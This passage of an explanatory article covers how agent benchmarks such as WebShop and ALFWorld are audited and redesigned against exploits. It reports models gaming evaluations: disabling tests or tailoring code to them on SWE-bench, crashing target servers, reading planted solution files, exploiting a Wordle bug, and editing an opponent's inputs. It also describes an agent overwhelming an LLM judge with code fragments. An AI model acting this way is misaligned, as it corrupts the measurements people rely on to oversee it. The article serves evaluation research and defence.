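
A result of zero means BenchJack found no further exploit, but a stronger attacker might find one. The attacker and the repairer were also built on the same coding agent, Claude Code, so they could miss the same flaws.

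Repairs can also make a benchmark worse for honest agents. One repair to OSWorld gives a score of zero on any task whose expected answer comes from the virtual machine the agent controls. This blocks the exploit, but an honest agent can't pass those tasks either. A repair to MLE-bench requires a score strictly above the threshold for a gold medal. In one competition the threshold is the maximum score, so a perfect submission now gets silver. Both repairs reduce the number of exploitable tasks, but a scoring program that rejected everything would reduce it to zero. Each round of repair should therefore include a test that correct solutions still pass.

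Wang and colleagues mention two similar tools from other researchers. BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues introduced in 2026, automatically checks benchmarks for scoring defects and flawed tasks. A method by Beigi and colleagues trains a "hacker" to find weaknesses in reward models, which are models that learn to score an agent's output.

### Testing the checker with known answers

A success check is a program that classifies attempts, so developers can test it on attempts whose correct classification they already know. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone. The agent can look things up without limit, but a program called the verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference solution. The verifier requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent answered,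 and uses a language model to judge free text. It also checks the order of dependent actions and, where it matters, their timing.

Froger and colleagues altered reference solutions, knowing which changes would keep them correct and which would make them wrong, and confirmed that the verifier accepted the correct ones and rejected the wrong ones. These tests are quick, but they cover only mistakes someone has thought of, and the altered solutions may not resemble what agents do. Froger and colleagues therefore also labelled 450 real attempts by hand. The verifier accepted 95% of the correct attempts, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A simpler verifier, which gave a language model all the actions and criteria at once, was much too lenient, and only 53% of the attempts it accepted were correct.

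Good results on such a sample don't guarantee that the verifier will withstand training. When Froger and colleagues used an early version as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated fragments of code. These answers contained no useful information, but they overwhelmed the language-model judge, which accepted them. Adding a general check on the style of the answer solved the problem in later experiments. The 450 labelled attempts came from agents based on various models running on the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how the verifier would handle an agent trained against it. The comparison of WebShop's reward with human scores had the same weakness.

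Developers could easily produce altered solutions for both WebShop and ALFWorld. In ALFWorld, they could take a correct run with the bowl, visit the cabinets in a different order, and confirm that the run still passes. If they leave out the washing, the run should fail. In WebShop, a purchase should no longer earn the full reward if the requested colour is replaced with a different one, but it should still earn it if the colour is replaced with a synonym.

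Impossible tasks are another test, because any attempt that passes one must have exploited a fault. *Background*, a page by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases. A WebShop version could request products that the store doesn't sell. The share of purchases that earn full reward would measure how often the scoring program accepts the wrong product.

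### Reading transcripts and grading again

Once agents have run, developers can read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agents saw and did. Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. This includes finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't be available and satisfying the scoring program without doing the intended task.

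CAISI first used language models to review the transcripts for cheating. Each model received a transcript and information about the task and its intended solution, then rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and identified the relevant messages. CAISI counted a detection when the average confidence was at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating.

On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found answers on the internet in at least 0.3% of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of attempts succeeded because the model looked up a later version of the code, and at least 0.2% because it disabled checks or wrote code to suit particular tests. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, where some models crashed the target server by flooding it with data instead of using the intended security flaw.

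An average over several models can hide a problem with one of them. CAISI tested five models once each on 498 SWE-bench tasks, and the 0.2% corresponds to five cases in which a model disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests. All five came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1%. Failed attempts to cheat were also much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI tested on Cybench tried at least once to guess an answer, but no guess was right.

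A developer who cannot read every transcript needs a random sample large enough to be likely to include a faulty one. If a fault affects a share p of attempts, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1% of attempts, that chance is 63% with 100 transcripts and 95% with 300. The reader also has to recognise the fault, which may be hard without the original request and the scoring rules.

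Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) looked for exploits in *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, both before and after the evaluation. Before accepting a task, they told agents to maximise their scores without doing the intended work, and in some trials gave them the scoring program's source code. The final scoring program runs separately from the agent. After the evaluation, language models read all 2,912 attempts by 14 models, and people checked every finding that went into the results. This review found an attempted exploit in 38 attempts (1.3%). No tampering with the scoring program raised a score. Eight attempts that exploited the tasks in other ways had earned some reward, so Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which changed no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

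Transcripts can also reveal faults that make agents look worse than they are. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends looking for basic problems with tools and tasks as well as for cheating. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* highlights refusals and faulty tool use.

Human graders can then measure how many results a faulty check got wrong. Gan, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 165 WebArena tasks in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*. They gave GPT-5.5 a memory aid and ran it with and without written guidance for the tasks, at limits of 15 and 25 steps. They then reviewed every failed attempt and changed a failure to a success only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the requirements. They looked first at the state of the website and the screenshots, and never let the agent's own notes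 outweigh that evidence.

| GPT-5.5 set-up | Successes, automatic check | Successes after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, memory aid | 49 | 58 |
| 15 steps, memory aid and guidance | 49 | 61 |
| 25 steps, memory aid | 43 | 57 |
| 25 steps, memory aid and guidance | 51 | 63 |

The review raised scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Many of the rejected answers were right but in the wrong format. The errors also affected comparisons. With the memory aid alone, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when allowed more steps, but after the review the difference was one task.

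Gan and colleagues did not review the attempts that the check accepted, so their corrections could only raise the scores. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena also accepts some wrong answers. The true success rates could therefore be lower than the corrected ones, and a complete review would need to sample both passes and failures.

### An audit of WebShop and ALFWorld

The checklist's two questions and BenchJack's eight classes can also be applied to WebShop and ALFWorld. In the tables, "established" means that published results, logged episodes or the benchmark's definition show the point directly. "Inferred" means that the point follows from how the environment works but has not been tested directly.

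| Question | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent pass without the ability in question? | Sometimes. Buying the first result succeeds on 9.6% of requests (established) | Yes, if the ability is flexible search. Patrol solves every unseen game (established) |
| Can a capable agent solve every task? | Probably, if the store contains the original product and the search can find it (inferred) | Yes for the unseen games, because Patrol solved them all (established) |
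| Does the check pass only true successes? | No. It gave full reward for LED lights instead of a remote control (established) | Probably, as far as the stated goal is concerned (inferred) |
| Does it pass every true success? | No. Suitable shoes lost half their reward because of their title (established) | Probably, because it looks at objects and not at the route (inferred) |
| Can an agent pass by doing nothing? | No, because it has to buy something (inferred) | Probably not, because the goal should not be met at the start (inferred) |

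ALFWorld also shows why auditors need a strong automatic solver. The benchmark's own expert fails 13 of the 134 unseen games, so an auditor who relied on it might have concluded that those games were impossible.

The second table covers six of the eight classes of fault:

| Class of fault | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | Absent if the agent can only search and click (inferred) | Absent if the agent can only send game commands (inferred) |
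| Reachable answers | Hidden in normal use, but readable by an agent with access to the benchmark's files (inferred) | The action list shows when the target is within reach (established) |
| Language-model judge | None (established) | None (established) |
| Loose text matching | Present in the comparison of product titles (established) | Absent, because the check uses facts about objects (established) |
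| Gaps in the scoring rules | Present. Details missing from the record don't count (established) | Present. The check ignores damage and other side effects (inferred) |
| Trust in the agent's own results | Absent. The program scores the purchase itself (inferred) | Absent. The program reads the state of the game (inferred) |

The remaining two classes depend on the installation. Checking whether either scoring program runs an agent's text as code requires reading its source, and an agent's permissions depend on the software that connects it to the environment.

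The answers about a shared environment and trusted results would change if the agent could run programs on the computer that hosts the benchmark. Many current agents can run programs when they work on software. In WebShop, such an agent might read the hidden record of the request or alter the reward. In ALFWorld, it might run the expert, which can read the game's internal facts. A developer who connects either environment to a general-purpose agent should therefore repeat the audit, even if the tasks are unchanged.

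In ordinary use, WebShop's most serious fault is giving full reward for the wrong product, so human graders should start with purchases that received full reward. ALFWorld's main weakness concerns the first question, about what ability an agent needs to pass.

### Correct outcomes that audits miss

Most of these methods would find nothing suspicious in Patrol's ten-step run with the bowl. BenchJack looks for high scores earned without doing the intended task, and Patrol does the task. A person reading the transcript would see an agent search three cabinets, wash a bowl and put it away. A human grader would agree that the clean bowl was in a cabinet, and tests with altered solutions would show that the success check works.

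The checklist comes closest to finding the problem, because its first question is whether an agent can succeed without the intended ability. But its points mostly concern faults in the tools, the environment and the reference answers. An auditor could go through all of them without writing a script that searches a room in a fixed order. An agent that does nothing is a useful test for τ-bench but too weak a test for ALFWorld. Even choosing randomly from the action list solves only one of the 134 unseen games, so an auditor who tried nothing more would conclude that the benchmark is hard to pass without skill.

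Whether Patrol's success counts as a fault also depends on what the benchmark is for. CAISI judges cheating by what the evaluator wanted to measure, regardless of what the model understood or intended. By that standard, an agent that finds the bowl through the action list invalidates a test of reading descriptions, but not a test of completing chores. The transcript could be identical either way, so an auditor needs a written statement of the ability the score is supposed to measure, and then a test like LOOKOUT to find out whether the agent relies on that ability.

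## Designing environments and reports that a routine cannot satisfy

Benchmark designers can build tests like LOOKOUT's into the environment. They can remove information that duplicates the state, vary the layout and the effects of actions, make the score depend on every stated requirement, and plant shortcuts whose use a program can detect. Each change has a drawback, and some can make the benchmark measure something else.

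### Removing information that duplicates the state

Deleting ALFWorld's action list, the obvious fix, also takes away the agent's vocabulary. When Chen and Chen deleted it, none of their six agents solved any games.

A better design would give agents the vocabulary without revealing the state. At the start of every episode, the environment could print the same command templates, such as "take [object] from [receptacle]", and the same list of valid names, including objects that are not in the room. An agent could then learn an object's location only from an observation or by trying a command. Agents would issue more invalid commands than they do now, and existing agents would probably need retraining. The new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

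A task description can also give away the answer. *ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated shops and tasks for them. One of its automatic checks rejects a task if the answer the agent must report appears word for word in the request, because an agent could then pass by repeating the request without opening a page. The check takes almost no computation, but it misses paraphrased answers.

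### Changing layouts and the effects of actions

Patrol succeeds because ALFWorld keeps objects in predictable places and valid commands always work. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change such regularities without rewriting the environment. EnvHarness is a software layer between the agent and an existing environment, with three kinds of component that the paper illustrates using the ALFWorld task "put a clean mug on the desk".

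| Component | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The starting state | Put the mug in a drawer and close it before the agent starts |
| Contract | The available actions, their results or the text the agent sees | Show only the first two sentences of the room description |
| Chain | The length of the episode | Add a second task, to heat a potato and put it on the countertop |

A Stage runs ordinary commands, so it can only produce situations that are possible in the game. In a Chain, the agent must pass the original success checks of both tasks.

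A program called EnvRigger uses a language model to choose and write Stages and Contracts for a particular agent:

1. It runs the agent five times on the original task.
2. The model reads the records and identifies a weakness, such as repeating the same actions.
3. It writes one or more components that target the weakness.
4. EnvRigger runs the agent five times in the altered environment. The model then accepts, revises or rejects the change, with at most five rounds of revision.

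The model is warned not to make a task impossible, but five attempts are a weak test of whether the task can still be solved. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. In ALFWorld, a script with access to the solution could separately check that the altered game can still be won.

Huang and colleagues used the altered games to produce short written advice for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then tested the model on ordinary ALFWorld games. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

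| Source of the advice | Seen games (%) | Unseen games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| Original games | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Altered games | 66.2 | 70.4 |

The nine-point gain on unseen games over advice from the original games is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Results from reinforcement learning are less clear. Training Qwen3-8B on altered games instead of the original ones raised its success on seen games from 81.4% to 87.9%, but it solved one fewer unseen game. On WebShop, its success rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4% and its task score from 75.6 to 79.2, so more than half of the gain in task score came from imperfect purchases. EnvHarness keeps the original scoring program, so a WebShop agent in an altered store could still earn full reward for the LED lights.

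All these tests used the original tasks, so although they are evidence that varied environments can improve training, they don't show that the agents learned to search more flexibly. One piece of advice was to look on countertops and tables before opening drawers and cabinets, which is a search order that Patrol could also follow.

Hiding the mug in a drawer would not stop Patrol either, because it already opens closed receptacles. Designers could put objects in unlikely places and allow fewer steps, but if they placed objects at random, no search order would be better than any other. The room also needs clues that a flexible agent can use, such as a note saying someone left the bowls by the window. An agent that read the note would finish sooner than one that followed a fixed order.

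Altered environments also take a lot of computation. On ALFWorld, Huang and colleagues used about 228 million tokens, compared with 64 million for a method in which a language model simulates the environment. EnvHarness requires an environment that can return to a known starting state, which rules out live shops where purchases are final.

Changes tailored to one agent are better suited to training than to comparing agents. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues asked EnvRigger for ALFWorld tasks that the agent would solve 40% to 60% of the time. The share of tasks in that range rose from 6% to 80%, and the average success rate fell from 74% to 48%. A stronger agent would get harder tasks and could end up with the same score, so a benchmark has to give every agent the same altered tasks.

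### Making every requirement count

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, built a Chinese-language successor to WebShop with products from the online marketplace Taobao. They compare WebShop's formula, which they call the loose reward, with a strict one:

strict reward = type score × share of attributes matched × share of options matched × price score

The loose reward adds up the requirements that a purchase meets, while the strict reward multiplies the shares, so a complete failure in any category reduces the reward to zero. For the sneakers with two attributes, two options and a price limit, the two formulas give these rewards:

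| Purchase | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right shoe and colour, wrong size | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Right shoe and options, over the price limit | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right shoe, no colour or size chosen | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cheap sneaker with none of the requested features | 0.2 | 0 |

The strict reward still gives half credit for shoes that don't fit, so it can't replace the success rate. The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. Averaged over four kinds of shopping task, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest loose reward (61.5, compared with 59.5 for GPT-5), but GPT-5 had the highest success rate (32.7%, compared with 31.5%).

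Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each reward to find out which is better for learning. In some settings, the agent had to ask a simulated shopper for details or use a profile of the shopper's preferences.

| Setting | Success after training on the loose reward (%) | Success after training on the strict reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| Complete request with a profile | 33.0 | 38.4 |
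| Conversation | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| Conversation with a profile | 28.4 | 28.3 |

Training on the strict reward gave a higher success rate in three settings and made almost no difference in the fourth. It also gave a higher loose reward in all four, even though the loose reward includes partial credit. The table has one result per setting, so chance could explain the smaller gaps. The experiment also did not include a reward given only for complete success.

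Neither formula can penalise an error in a detail that the record leaves out, such as the round neckline.

### Planting shortcuts that a program can detect

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) detect reward hacking by putting known shortcuts into the environment and having a program record when an agent uses one. Researchers usually look for reward hacking by reading transcripts after a test. The paper's benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, uses 21 text games, including Wordle, Minesweeper and several negotiation games. A wrapper around each game gives the agent a simulated file system in which it can list, read and change files.

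The wrapper offers four kinds of shortcut. In single-player games, the agent can find either the solution in a file or an exploitable bug in the source code. In Wordle, for example, the program fills out a short guess with letters from the secret word, so guessing one letter reveals the other four. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or edit a file whose text the game adds to the opponent's input.

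Roth and colleagues tested 12 models. Each attempt consisted of three consecutive games, and the model remembered the earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a model used the planted shortcut at least once.

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading instructions | Editing input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
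| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8 | 40 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12 | 50 | 28.6 | 0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6 | 40 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
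| All models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

A low rate for one shortcut doesn't predict a low rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate for bugs and by far the highest for editing the opponent's input. The bug test has only 25 attempts, five for each of five games, so a rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

In further tests with five models, hacking generally increased as the games became harder, for example when a model had two guesses in Wordle instead of six. Forbidding hacks reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When a model played ten Wordle games in a row, it almost always used the solution file again after using it once.

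The program can establish that an agent opened a file, but not why. The prompt told agents that they had access to the user's files, and the benchmark's standard instructions did not forbid reading them. An agent that opened the solution out of curiosity would count as hacking. In the easiest version of one experiment, the prompt gave the solution's location, and two models read the solution every time. They never read it in the harder versions. Repeated use of an exploit and the agent's written reasoning are better evidence of intent. In one Wordle game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that a short guess would reveal the secret word and that it would exploit this.

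A low rate of shortcut use is also ambiguous, because agents often overlook useful information, as they did with the solutions planted in AppWorld. Logs should therefore record both whether the agent came across the shortcut and whether it used it.

Roth and colleagues also report win rates for games in which the agent used no shortcut. These rates may overstate honest ability, because agents hack more in hard games, so the remaining games are easier on average.

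A similar method could work in ALFWorld. The decoy action list already contains a planted shortcut, since a program can record every time an agent tries to take a bowl that the observation shows is not there. In WebShop, designers could add a page that exposes the hidden record of the request and log every visit. But someone has to write the planted bugs for each game, and the method assumes that the original environment has no bugs. An agent that never opens the planted page in WebShop could still be gaining reward from the lenient product-type rule.

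### Two successors to WebShop

ShopGym and ShopSimulator address different weaknesses of WebShop. In ShopGym, a coding agent explores a real online store and writes an anonymous description of its structure. Other agents build a working shop from the description and fix the faults that automatic checks find. Each shop costs about $60 to generate, and people now spend about ten minutes checking it, down from an hour.

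Savadikar and colleagues also built "twins" of three real shops, keeping the products but replacing names and contact details. GPT-5 attempted matched tasks three times in each version and succeeded in 72.7% of runs in the real shops and 72.4% in the twins.

| Type of task | Real shops (%) | Twins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Find a similar product | 88.9 | 93.3 |
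| Browse a collection | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Use a filter | 66.7 | 75.8 |
| Complete a journey with several steps | 60.4 | 55.6 |
| Find the returns policy | 44.4 | 66.7 |
| Find the shipping policy | 11.1 | 22.2 |

The overall rates are close because larger differences partly cancel out. The differences for policies may mean little, because the policy percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests only nine runs each. If so, the gap for returns policies is two runs.

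In 26.8% of matched pairs, GPT-5 succeeded in one version and failed in the other. Some of these differences would occur even if it ran twice in the same shop. An agent with a 72.5% chance of success on every task would get different results in about 40% of pairs, though the figure would be lower if it always passed some tasks and always failed others. Repeated runs in the same real shop would show how much of the 26.8% comes from the twins.

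The comparison also doesn't directly validate the shops with invented products. Savadikar and colleagues compared only the structure of these shops with that of real ones, and found fewer ways to move between pages (an average of 188, compared with 314 in real shops).

ShopSimulator focuses on choosing between similar products. Its experiments use a catalogue of about 24,000 items, with around 120 similar products in each of the smallest categories. Annotators wrote each request without copying the product's title, and checked that no similar product met all the requirements. An agent therefore can't rely on title words copied into the request or on a shortage of similar products, as it might in a small WebShop store.

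The scoring program is much closer to the original. It matches attributes and options approximately, and looks for missing attributes in the product's title and description. This credits more good purchases, but it also lets a seller's search terms count as product qualities. The program keeps WebShop's lenient rule on title overlap, so the LED lights would pass that check again.

| WebShop fault | ShopGym | ShopSimulator |
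|---|---|---|
| Credit for purchases that miss requirements | Removed, because runs pass or fail | Kept in the loose reward and reduced in the strict one |
| Product type judged by title overlap | Removed | Kept |
| Approximate matching of product details | Replaced by a language-model judge | Kept |
| Details missing from the scoring record | Reduced, because the judge sees the whole request | Probably kept |
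| Too few similar products in small stores | Not specifically addressed | Removed |
| One page design for every product | Removed, because shops differ | Kept |

ShopGym's judge introduces a risk that WebShop doesn't have. GPT-5 decides whether each run succeeded, partly from the agent's own account of what it did, so a persuasive but false account could mislead it. In the comparison with real shops, GPT-5 was also the agent, so the judge may miss the same errors the agent does. Human graders should check a sample of the judge's decisions.

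ShopSimulator's unique targets make its scoring errors easy to measure. If the annotators were right, no other product should earn the full reward. A program could list every case in which one did, and people could check whether the product was a real match or a scoring error.

### A reporting form

Better environments will take time to spread, and researchers will keep using the old ones. A standard reporting form would make results from the old environments easier to interpret. The ALFWorld columns below show the published results for GiGPO-7B, the strongest agent that Chen and Chen tested. The last column lists what a WebShop paper should report.

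| Item | ALFWorld, unseen games | ALFWorld, seen games | For WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 134 text games, action list, two steps of history, 50-step limit, one attempt each | 140 games, otherwise the same | Number of products and instructions, results per page, price rule, step limit and what counts as a step |
| Do-nothing policy | Unknown | Unknown | Score of an agent that never buys |
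| Scripted policy | 100% (Patrol) | 98.6% (Patrol) | Score of buying the first result in the same store |
| Strict success | 91.8% | 97.1% | Share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1 |
| Partial credit | Unknown | Unknown | Task score |
| Success with the decoy list | 83.6% | 89.3% | Success after a change to one requirement |
| Success with silent failures | 87.3% | 93.6% | Success when some clicks have no effect |
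| 95% interval for strict success | 86% to 95% | 93% to 99% | Interval that accounts for repeated instructions |
| Reviewed episodes | Unknown | Unknown | Number of full-reward purchases checked and number rejected |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the usual approximation when the success rate is close to 100%. They cover chance variation in the games and attempts, but not variation between training runs.

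Most of the unknown cells would take little work to fill. A do-nothing policy needs no language model, and partial credit could be the share of goal conditions met at the end of an episode, as in ALFRED. Chen and Chen's full set of tests takes between 15 and 40 minutes per agent on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. Reviewing episodes takes more human time, but even a small random sample would give readers more information than an empty cell.

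The script should face the same changes as the agent. With silent failures, GiGPO-7B does far better than ordinary Patrol but worse than Patrol with the retry rule.

### When a harder test measures the wrong thing

Once researchers publish altered games, others can train agents on them. Chen and Chen warn that people could tune agents to pass their tests "without perceiving more". This matters less when an agent can pass only by learning the skill being tested. To ignore false entries in the action list, for example, an agent has to look for the bowl in the observation, which is what the test is meant to check. But if an agent learns to repeat a command after "Nothing happens", it may have learned only that rule.

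Designers can make such narrow learning less useful by publishing the program that generates the changes but keeping the test games private. They can also reserve some kinds of change for the test games. An agent trained on silent failures could face a game that reports a failure in different words, or one in which repeating the command never works and the agent has to find another object.

A low score in an altered game may also reflect the agent's unfamiliarity with the change. The control agent that Chen and Chen propose would test this most directly. An easier check is to add an equally unusual change that is irrelevant to the task. If false entries for candles reduce success as much as false entries for the bowl the agent needs, the longer list is probably causing the drop. If only the false bowl entries reduce success, the agent was probably using the list to find the bowl.

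Stricter checks can also reject correct solutions, as two of the repairs in BenchJack's tests did. In one of ShopGym's two test set-ups, a run fails automatically if the agent never visits the expected web address, even if it finds the right product through the search bar. In the other, the address is only a hint to the judge. Missing a required address accounted for 40% of GPT-5's failures in the real shops, or about 11% of all runs. Some of these failures were deserved, because many tasks tell the agent to visit a particular collection, but a shopper who only wants the product would not care how the agent reached it.

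Designers can guard against this by keeping a set of correct solutions that take different routes and running all of them after every change to the environment or the scoring program. For ShopGym, the set could include the same correct basket reached through the menu, the search bar and a direct link. For ALFWorld's silent failures, Patrol with the retry rule already serves this purpose on the unseen games. It solves all 134, so any game an agent fails there was winnable.
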